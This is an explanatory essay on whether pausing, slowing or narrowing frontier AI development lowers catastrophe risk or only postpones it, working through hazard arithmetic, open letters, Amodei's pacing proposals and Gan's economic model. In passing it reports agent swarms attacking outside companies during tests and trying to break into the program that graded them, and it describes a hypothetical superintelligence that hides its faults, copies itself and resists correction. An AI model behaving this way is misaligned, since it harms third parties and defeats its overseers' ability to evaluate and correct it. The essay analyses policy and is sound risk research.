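# Does pausing or narrowing a large AI project reduce its risk or only delay it?

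## What it means to pause or narrow an AI project, and how to tell less risk from later risk

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers expect these models to become dangerous as they grow stronger, and have asked companies or governments to halt, slow or narrow the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, a position the philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would accept slowing research to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2040.

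Proposals to pause or narrow an AI project rest on the claim that stopping for a while, or doing less, makes the whole project safer. People often confuse this with a weaker claim, that little can go wrong while the work is stopped. If only the weaker claim is true, the pause only delays the risk. To tell whether a pause reduces risk or delays it, one needs to know exactly what stops and how risk adds up over time.

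### How developers make and release a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the software turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages that overlap in practice.

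Developers first collect and clean the data. Then they pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before customers can use it. Developers refine the base model in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, for instance by checking whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Post-training needs less compute (chips, data centres and electricity) than pre-training. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so testing is part of development as well as a final check.

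The developer then builds the finished model into a product with filters, a chat window, web access and other tools. It may let its own staff use the model (internal deployment) or offer it to the public through an app or an interface that other companies' software can use. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer watches how people use the model and keeps updating it.

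A developer can halt or cut back the work at any of these points, and what remains afterwards depends a lot on when it does so. If it cancels a pre-training run, no stronger model appears, but the existing models keep serving customers and the reserved chips remain available. If it stops after pre-training, a base model already exists as a file, which somebody could steal or the company could quickly start developing again. A halt during reinforcement learning or testing leaves a model that may be nearly finished. It may also stop the experiments that would show what is wrong with the model, unless the developer keeps those running.

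Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. A company may call a postponed public launch a pause while its own engineers use the model every day, and outsiders generally know little about systems used this way. After release, the developer can still restrict or switch off any model it runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

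Halting one stage of development also does not hold capability constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A ban on large pre-training runs would still allow both. Users also add abilities. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with released models, warns that people may connect a model to new tools, or build it into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, in ways not anticipated in any assessment before release.

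### Pause, slowdown, narrowing and cancellation

A developer pauses an AI project when it stops the training, testing or use of a system but intends to resume. For example, a company might find that its model keeps getting out of the test environment, suspend the training run for three weeks to repair the environment, and then continue.

A slowdown keeps development going at a reduced rate. One design, which the economist Gan (2026) takes from the AI Futures Project in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reserves at least 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. But people use the word "slowdown" for very different rates of progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces a comment by Dean W. Ball, who signed an open letter on "pacing" AI and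 has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Others use the same language for holding off superintelligence until 2040.

Narrowing, or rescoping, means continuing a project with fewer abilities, users, tools or aims. For example, a company narrows its model if it keeps selling it but removes web access. *Deployment Corrections* lists sixteen cuts of this sort for models already on the market. A developer can admit only approved users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs, forbid the model to set itself new sub-goals, or replace a general model with versions fitted to single applications. Some of these cuts reduce the model's own abilities, while others only limit what people can get out of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the ability to produce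 them. Narrowing can also be temporary. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company responds to misuse by restoring an hourly limit on requests for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, then lifts the limit several months later.

Cancellation ends the work with no plan to resume. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it generated false information. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. *Deployment Corrections* predicts that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products are built on it.

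### Hazard, and how it adds up

A project's hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any event that can happen only once.

Hazards add up from month to month. At 0.01 a month for twelve months, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. To turn a cumulative hazard H into a probability, one computes 1 − e^(−H), where e is the constant 2.718. Here that gives

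1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The result falls a little short of 12 because the later months matter only in those cases where the earlier ones went well.

Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when hazards are small, but they differ widely when hazards are large. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. It is therefore easier to add and subtract hazards first and convert to a probability at the end. Total risk is the probability over the whole path to a given capability, including any months when the project is paused.

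Nobody has measured such hazards for AI. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's own judgement about a period of very fast progress, given in a worked example. Gan, who builds on that example, also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Such arithmetic can show what follows from a judgement but cannot improve it.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a state, so even a month at a standstill can be dangerous. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. Unless somebody deflects them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the period is longer. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

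Gan applies the distinction between state and step hazard to AI companies. State hazard accumulates with each month that a model of a given capability exists or is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accumulates with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a pause, the company takes no steps, but the models it keeps running still add state hazard.

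Time alone therefore doesn't make the steps ahead less dangerous. The company will take them when it resumes, and they will be as dangerous in December as they would have been in June unless somebody has gained safety knowledge in the meantime. Safety knowledge is understanding and methods that lower the hazard of present and later models. This reasoning assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If a company came out of a pause with unused chips and new methods (an overhang) and rushed the next steps, they might be more dangerous than before.

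Writers use "state" and "step" differently. In the older usage, the "state" is the world before superintelligence, exposed to asteroids and other threats, and AI is the step. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the terms this way in arguing that delay gives researchers more time to make the AI step safer, while the other risks accumulate. Bostrom judged those background risks low compared with the step, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on his book. Gan treats existing AI models as a source of state hazard. This sense is more useful for a single project, because a company can do something about its own models but very little about asteroids.

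### The same capability, with and without the halt

A pause reduces risk, rather than only delaying it, if the total risk on the way to the same capability is lower with the pause than without it.

Suppose a company needs ten more months to reach its target, and the cumulative hazard over those months is 0.30, which makes the total risk 26 percent. If the company first pauses for six months but keeps its present model in service at a hazard of 0.01 a month, the pause adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard. The hazard after the pause depends on what its researchers have learned by then.

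| Path | Hazard during the halt | Hazard on the rest of the path | Cumulative hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Pause; safety work removes a third of the later hazard | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Pause; safety work removes a fifth of the later hazard | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Pause; nothing learned, model switched off | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 26% |
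| Pause; nothing learned, model in service | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 30% |

If safety work removes a third of the later hazard, the pause lowers total risk. If it removes a fifth, it only offsets the risk added by waiting, and the company faces the same 26 percent risk half a year later. The result is the same if the company learns nothing but switches the model off. If it learns nothing and keeps the model in service, the pause raises total risk.

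The same arithmetic applies to a slowdown. Suppose half of the original 0.30 is state hazard and half is step hazard, and the company takes twenty months instead of ten without learning anything more. The state hazard doubles to 0.30 and the step hazard stays at 0.15, so the total hazard rises to 0.45 and the total risk to 36 percent.

Comparing the two companies on the same calendar date, instead of at the same capability, is misleading. Suppose 0.12 of the original 0.30 falls in the first six months. By then, the company that continued has run a risk of 11 percent, and the one that paused with its model in service has run a risk of 6 percent. The pause seems to have cut the risk roughly in half, even in the case where total risk rises to 30 percent, because most of the paused company's risk is still to come.

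A month without a catastrophe during the pause is even weaker evidence. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, 99 months in 100 pass without a catastrophe, and if it is a tenth of that, 999 in 1,000 do. One such month therefore barely helps to distinguish the two hazards, and it is no evidence about the risk from the stronger models that come after the pause.

Narrowing is harder to judge than pausing, because the narrowed project may never reach the same capability. If a company leaves out an ability and adds it a year later, it has postponed a step, and the same reasoning applies as for a pause. If it never adds the ability, the project avoids the risk of that step but also loses whatever good the ability would have done. This does reduce the project's risk, but anyone comparing the narrowed project with the original should say that the two end with different capabilities.

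### Whose risk, and what counts as risk

The risk of one project is only part of the risk to the world. If three companies each run a hazard of 0.01 a month, the world faces a hazard of 0.03 a month, and halting one company's project removes at most a third of it. A company that cancels its project and destroys its models reduces its own future hazard to zero, but a rival may build the same thing with less care. How soon the rival could do this depends on the catch-up time, which is how long it needs to reach the capability of the developer that stopped. Gan, following the AI Futures Project, puts the catch-up time at about a year for the leading country's closest rival, and treats it as a fixed deadline without modelling what the rival does.

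There are also dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom insists that no path is free of risk, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might wait for a more skilful surgeon but could die of the disease in the meantime. Anyone deciding whether a pause is wise has to count such dangers, but they are irrelevant to the narrower question of whether the pause makes the AI project itself less likely to end in catastrophe.

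"Risk" also has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes, among others, the probability of an unwanted event from that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Total risk is a probability, so it would not fall if a precaution made a catastrophe less severe but no less likely.

Lost service and lateness should each be measured separately from risk. Customers lose services when a company moves compute away from them, and they wait longer for better models. Gan reports the value of those lost services alongside the probability of catastrophe, without converting one into the other. Lateness is how many months later a given capability arrives than it otherwise would have. The amount of service lost does not by itself determine whether a pause is worthwhile. In the invented example, the company that switches its model off and learns nothing gives up six months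 of service and arrives six months late, but its total risk is 26 percent, the same as if it had never stopped.

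## The arguments for and against a pause

A pause lowers total risk only if people use the time to make later steps safer. Advocates want time for researchers to learn how to control stronger models, for governments and other institutions to prepare, and for evidence to come in before anyone takes an irreversible step. Opponents doubt that a pause would achieve this. Some also expect progress to jump when the pause ends, and others fear that it would become permanent.

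### What the time is for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an early and much-discussed open letter with 31,810 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Research on existing models would continue. Meanwhile, laboratories and outside experts would write common safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would set up AI regulators, track large stocks of chips and make developers liable for harm. The letter does not explain why six months would be enough time for all this.

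Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. He compares research on their alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes that with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

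Amodei gives two reasons for wanting that time now. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, during a test, although nobody had asked the agents to. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal judgement, and he offers no calculation for it. His proposal, which he calls "pacing", is a slowdown in the terms used here. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

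More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already made the more modest request that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together.

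The signatories disagree about whether a slowdown will be needed. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks survival depends on one. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening it was published. We cannot infer from these figures what AI researchers in general prefer, because people who disagree with a letter do not sign it, and neither do most people who are undecided or busy.

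Several of the hoped-for benefits of a pause come from giving society time to prepare, rather than from research on the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July attack that companies may have to pace development so that society can "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The think tank IFP, for example, notes in its assessment of the July letter that AI models can already design working viral genomes, and defenders may be unable to develop countermeasures as fast as models improve. A pause would let defenders catch up with existing abilities.

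It is less clear that a pause would produce the missing evidence. IFP finds good support for the claim that AI companies are automating their research, but much less for any particular forecast of how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic measured a steeper trend for its recent models, whereas the research organisation Epoch AI had found no acceleration as of August 2026. More months of data would help settle the question, but the data come from companies building and testing new models, which a complete halt would interrupt.

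### A halt without an end date

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a pause of a year or two would not be enough, and Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. They reason that people can correct a faulty machine only while they can still intervene. Soares compares building a safe superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. A system much more capable than its developers might hide its faults, copy itself elsewhere and resist correction, so the first attempt has to succeed. The necessary safety knowledge must therefore exist before anyone builds the system, and nobody can say when it will.

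Soares also argues that we don't need to settle how large the danger is to justify a pause. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he says experts are divided between those who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is strong on the size of the risk, but it leaves out the possibility that somebody else builds the same AI, and it treats the loss from doing without that AI as small.

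People who are less certain also want a halt. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports one because he expects the research to take a long time. He writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent systems permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

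*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI developers to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but corrected this to 85 after Amodei put figures on it in November. He thinks the driver has to stop. Slowing down helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Amodei in effect believes that developers can see danger in time, because incidents like the one in July reveal faults while the damage is still small. Häggström, Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such warning, or none that people would recognise in time.

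The two sides also disagree about how much time a slowdown would provide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the waiting period is only one of Amodei's proposals. Still, by this estimate the rule would provide less than half of the shorter period he had asked for in September.

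### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Critics of the 2023 letter argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was supposed to help. Safety researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If nobody may train anything stronger than GPT-4, they can only test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker systems, which in the critics' view already behaved well. The critics pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory, much of which has proved irrelevant to modern systems. They also doubted that a pause could stop capabilities work without affecting safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, made language models both better behaved and much more useful.

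The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no suitable model at all, whereas a pause would leave them every model that exists on the day it begins. The value of that access depends on whether researchers can still learn from those models. The critics had some reason to doubt this in 2023, and Amodei agrees with them about that year, but it is much harder to doubt now. In the July incident, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Researchers could study the causes of this behavior for a long time without training a stronger model.

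Stronger models can also do some of the research. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers the same open problem in AI safety and a similar amount of time, five to seven days. IFP reports that the models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. This partly supports the critics, because a pause in 2023 would have delayed such capable assistants. But it also makes a pause today more valuable than one in 2023, since each month of waiting now yields more research. One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, but now thinks six more months might be decisive because agents have sped up the best alignment researchers he knows so much.

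Anthropic's result is limited evidence because it concerns a single problem, two people and a company testing its own product. The researchers could also score the outcome, which isn't possible for every safety question. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. A model that is good at raising a score may not help much with that. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous", and even taking those plans into account, he doubts that a solution is only a year or two away.

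Models that speed up safety research speed up other research too. According to IFP, Anthropic's models beat humans at speeding up AI training in a fixed amount of time. Without restrictions, a company will use its models for both safety and capabilities research, and it may build a stronger model before it finishes the safety work. A pause on capabilities research would reserve the models for safety research, provided the company could tell the two apart. It would not help with dangers that appear only in models nobody has built yet.

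### What builds up during a pause

The overhang argument is that when a pause ends, developers can put all the chips and methods developed in the meantime into a training run at once. Suppose governments forbid large training runs but leave the chip industry alone, as the signatories of the 2023 letter proposed. Manufacturers keep improving chips because they have many other buyers. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, which they can often do in small experiments. Even the models already in service become somewhat stronger, because cheaper computation lets them try more answers and check their work.

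Critics think the resulting jump would be more dangerous than steady progress to the same point. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, its developers can find and fix its flaws and use it to help test the next one. A jump would combine several of these steps without the chance to learn between them, so developers would face a model far stronger than any they had tested, with little time to react. The developer that made the jump first might also gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

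Past rates of progress suggest how much developers could gain from better chips and methods during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows by 15 percent in six months and by 74 percent in two years. Methods may improve faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. If the same rate held for frontier models and research continued at full speed, developers could do 1.6 times as much with the same computation after six months and 6.3 times as much after two years. Together, better chips and methods would give them 1.8 times the effective computation for the same money after a six-month pause and 11 times after a two-year one. Capability would rise by less, because each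 further doubling of computation brings a smaller gain.

These figures assume that chips and methods improve just as fast during a pause as before it. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, disputes this. If companies could not train larger models, they would order fewer chips and hire fewer researchers. Investors would spend less on new chip designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence. Engineers learn how to run a very large training job by running a slightly smaller one, which they cannot do during a pause. After a pause, capabilities would therefore not quickly reach the level they would have reached without one. The essay also cites the chip shortage of that period as strong evidence against a sudden jump. That seems less convincing, since a ban on large training runs would free many of the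 scarce chips.

The critics' two objections depend on each other, as a hypothetical example shows. Without a pause, a company would take 24 months to reach a dangerous level of capability. If it pauses for 12 months and then, because of the overhang, needs only 18 more to reach that level, the pause delays it by six months instead of 12. Its safety researchers lose six months with steadily improving models but gain 12 with the present ones. Overall, they learn more with the pause if they learn more than half as much from a month with the present models as from a month with improving ones.

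If the company caught up completely and covered the ground in 12 months, researchers would have to learn as much from the present models as from the improving ones for the pause to do no harm. So the pause does harm only if the rebound is fast and researchers learn comparatively little from today's models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes the same point and concludes that an overhang may make a pause less useful without making it harmful. The example counts only what researchers learn and leaves out any extra danger from the speed of the rebound itself. The effect of that speed on total risk depends on the risk model used.

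A narrower pause gains less time. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research would make up nearly all of the lost time. A pause meant to delay dangerous capabilities therefore has to restrict research as well as training.

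A government could also lift the ban by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs, which would spread out the jump that would follow if the ban ended all at once. Critics doubt that politicians would stick to a careful schedule once the ban had become controversial, and a longer ban would need a more careful schedule.

### Why a temporary pause might not end

A pause with a fixed end may run out before anybody has learned enough. A pause that ends only when developers can show that the next model is safe may last for decades, because no method exists for proving this, and a model might hide its intentions even from close inspection. A government that had imposed a six-month pause would face the same uncertainty at the end of it, and extending the pause would be the easy choice. A longer pause would also create a larger overhang, meaning a bigger expected jump in capabilities when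 the pause was lifted, which would strengthen the reasons for leaving it in place.

Temporary bans have become permanent before. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. The Future of Life Institute cited restrictions on human cloning and the modification of inherited genes as evidence that society can pause a dangerous technology. Those restrictions are also good evidence for opponents of a pause, since nobody knows whether governments will ever lift them.

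A ban lasting decades would need increasingly strict enforcement, because the price of computation has historically halved every two or three years. Even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back to its old level in about a decade, and better methods would lower the cost of training further. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large data centres, but they would eventually have to watch small companies and the publication of research. Opponents fear that this would require something close to a global police state, which might outlive its purpose. This objection is serious for a thirty-year ban but much weaker for a one-year pause, when the most capable models still require enormous data centres.

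A pause would also delay any benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a pause would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still prefer to wait, because a catastrophe would destroy everything, including the chance of those cures. They want an indefinite halt, so the warning that a pause might become indefinite would not dissuade them.

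Amodei takes this objection seriously, although he has not said how much weight he gives it. In November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that the first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause in that case. If not, Amodei's case rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safe development, which thezvi says Amodei's essay does not explain.

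### Leaving each company to set its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, sees no need for a coordinated slowdown. In a post of 15 September 2026, he argued that each company has enough reason to slow down when safety requires it, because people will not want agents that disregard their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its own Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking others to do the same. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also considers safety an engineering matter that requires no slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

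The Muse delay shows that a company can hold back a product by itself. But commercial incentives work best against faults that customers notice and harms that a company can afford to pay for. A catastrophe could cost the rest of the world far more than the developer owns, and a court could act only afterwards. Commercial incentives also did not prevent an incident at Meta in early August, when a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, attacked a real company during a test, according to Punto Informatico's article *Mark Zuckerberg*. Amodei wants to keep liability but considers it insufficient without regulation.

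Zuckerberg also cites foreign competition. In August he warned that any policy slowing the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage US leadership. Donald Trump made a similar argument after Amodei's September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion had some basis, because Amodei calls for cooperation but also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

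Lifland thinks rivalry with China is a reason to pause early. He argues that if the United States stopped first, it would show China that it was serious and gain time to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies could resume, moving as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends on the US lead being long enough to use some of it for negotiations. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government had offered to stop.

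## Models of a single developer: when a pause lowers total risk

People who argue about pauses often disagree about how much anyone would learn during one. A mathematical model can show how much learning a pause needs in order to lower total risk, and how that amount changes with the date of the pause, but it can't settle how much learning would occur. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model of a single AI company. His results need some caution because he is the only author, chose many of the numbers for illustration, and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, though he checked the output himself. The company in his model also obeys whatever rule the regulator sets, and rivals appear only as a limit on how late the company may be.

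### The hazard equation

The company divides a growing stock of compute among its customers, research that makes models stronger (capability research) and safety research. Gan follows it through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At any time in this period, the hazard is

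hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed is the capability the company gains each month, so k(F) × speed is the step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which multiplies both hazards by e^(−S). The hazards are at their full size when S is 0, half that size when S is 0.69, and a quarter when S is 1.39. The same knowledge also reduces the hazards from every later model. If H is the cumulative hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

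In the equation, a slowdown without learning adds state hazard but no step hazard. At half the speed, the company needs twice as many months to cover the same part of the scale. It faces the state hazard h(F) for twice as long, but the monthly step hazard, k(F) × speed, is half as large, so the total step hazard stays the same.

### A twelve-month pause with learning

Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals for US regulation. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that good regulation could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

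Gan represents the regulation as a twelve-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period. During the pause, the company does its usual amount of safety research and its compute does not grow. Afterwards, it develops its models exactly as it would have without the pause. Gan calculates that for such a pause to bring the risk down from 75 to 40 percent, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

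The calculation starts from a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. After twelve months of learning, about 36 percent of every later hazard is left, so the 1.386 shrinks to 0.493. Waiting adds some hazard too, because the company still has its present model. That model's state hazard starts at only 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn, so the whole year adds 0.018. The total is

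0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) ≈ 0.40.

This example illustrates the two percentages but does not confirm them. Both are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to reproduce them. The exercise adds the 8.3 percent figure, which shows how much safety researchers would have to achieve to justify the project's optimism about regulation, if the regulation works like an early pause.

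Gan also derives a condition that doesn't depend on the 40 percent. If the company resumes at its old pace, a pause lowers total risk whenever

(monthly growth of S) × (hazard still ahead) > (monthly state hazard of the present model).

At the start of the takeoff period, the hazard still ahead is 1.386 and the present model's state hazard is 0.00235, so safety research has to remove about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month for a pause to lower total risk. That is roughly a fiftieth of the 8.3 percent rate in the worked example. The required rate rises steeply, to about 4 percent a month for a pause that begins 14.8 months into the period and 8.3 percent for one that begins at 15.9 months.

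The requirement rises this way because Gan puts most of the danger near the end. The company's models speed up its own research, so it covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months, which contain three quarters of the cumulative hazard. A company that pauses early can prepare for very dangerous models while holding a fairly harmless one, whereas a company that pauses late already holds a dangerous model and has little left to prepare for. If the danger were spread more evenly, the company would have to learn more during an early pause for it to lower total risk.

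Whether a pause lowers risk does not depend on the overall size of the danger. If every hazard were a tenth as large, both sides of the condition for a pause to lower risk would shrink by the same factor. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and 75 percent can therefore agree that a given pause would reduce it, as long as they agree about how fast researchers learn and when the danger comes. They may still disagree about how much the reduction is worth.

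### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Setting the productivity of safety research to zero isolates the effect of the pause. A twelve-month pause at the start then adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, so total risk would rise slightly if nothing else changed.

Gan now lets the company's compute double every six months during the pause. The company resumes with four times the compute it had when it stopped, and covers the whole capability scale in about 11 months instead of 18. It therefore spends less time with the most capable and dangerous models, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. Even though nobody has learned anything during the pause, the net reduction is 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

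This reverses the usual overhang argument, since here the unused compute makes the pause safer. But the benefit depends on pausing early, while the developer's current model is still weak. A twelve-month pause leaves total risk unchanged if it begins 12.8 months into the takeoff period, and raises it if it begins later. A pause that begins at month 15 adds 7.7 percentage points.

The result also depends on Gan's assumption that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, which means that rushing doesn't raise the total step hazard. This seems optimistic, because a company in a hurry has less time to notice what is wrong with one model before it trains the next. If monthly step hazard grew with the square of speed, doubling the speed would quadruple the monthly hazard and halve the number of months, so the total would double. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold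 Aschenbrenner, distinguishes risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan cites it for the point that faster catch-up after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

The same change would make slowdowns look better. If the equation used the square of speed, a company that worked at half speed would halve its total step hazard, even if it learned nothing. Anyone who fears the overhang for this reason therefore has grounds to favour slow development in general, including a slow restart after a pause.

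Gan also counts risk only until the takeoff period ends, assuming that an AI still under control by then can help make its successors safe. If the finished AI remained dangerous, getting through the period quickly would reduce total risk less, because the company would reach the most dangerous state sooner.

When safety research does work, a fast restart leaves more risk than a return to the original pace, even in Gan's model, because the company has less time to learn as development continues. If the company pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability research compute to safety research and then returns to its original pace, the risk falls to 15 percent. If it restarts with all the extra compute after a similar pause, the risk is 20 percent.

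### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could apply to AI companies, roughly in order from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The project regards this pause as a stopgap, because companies could prepare training data in advance and their engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run.

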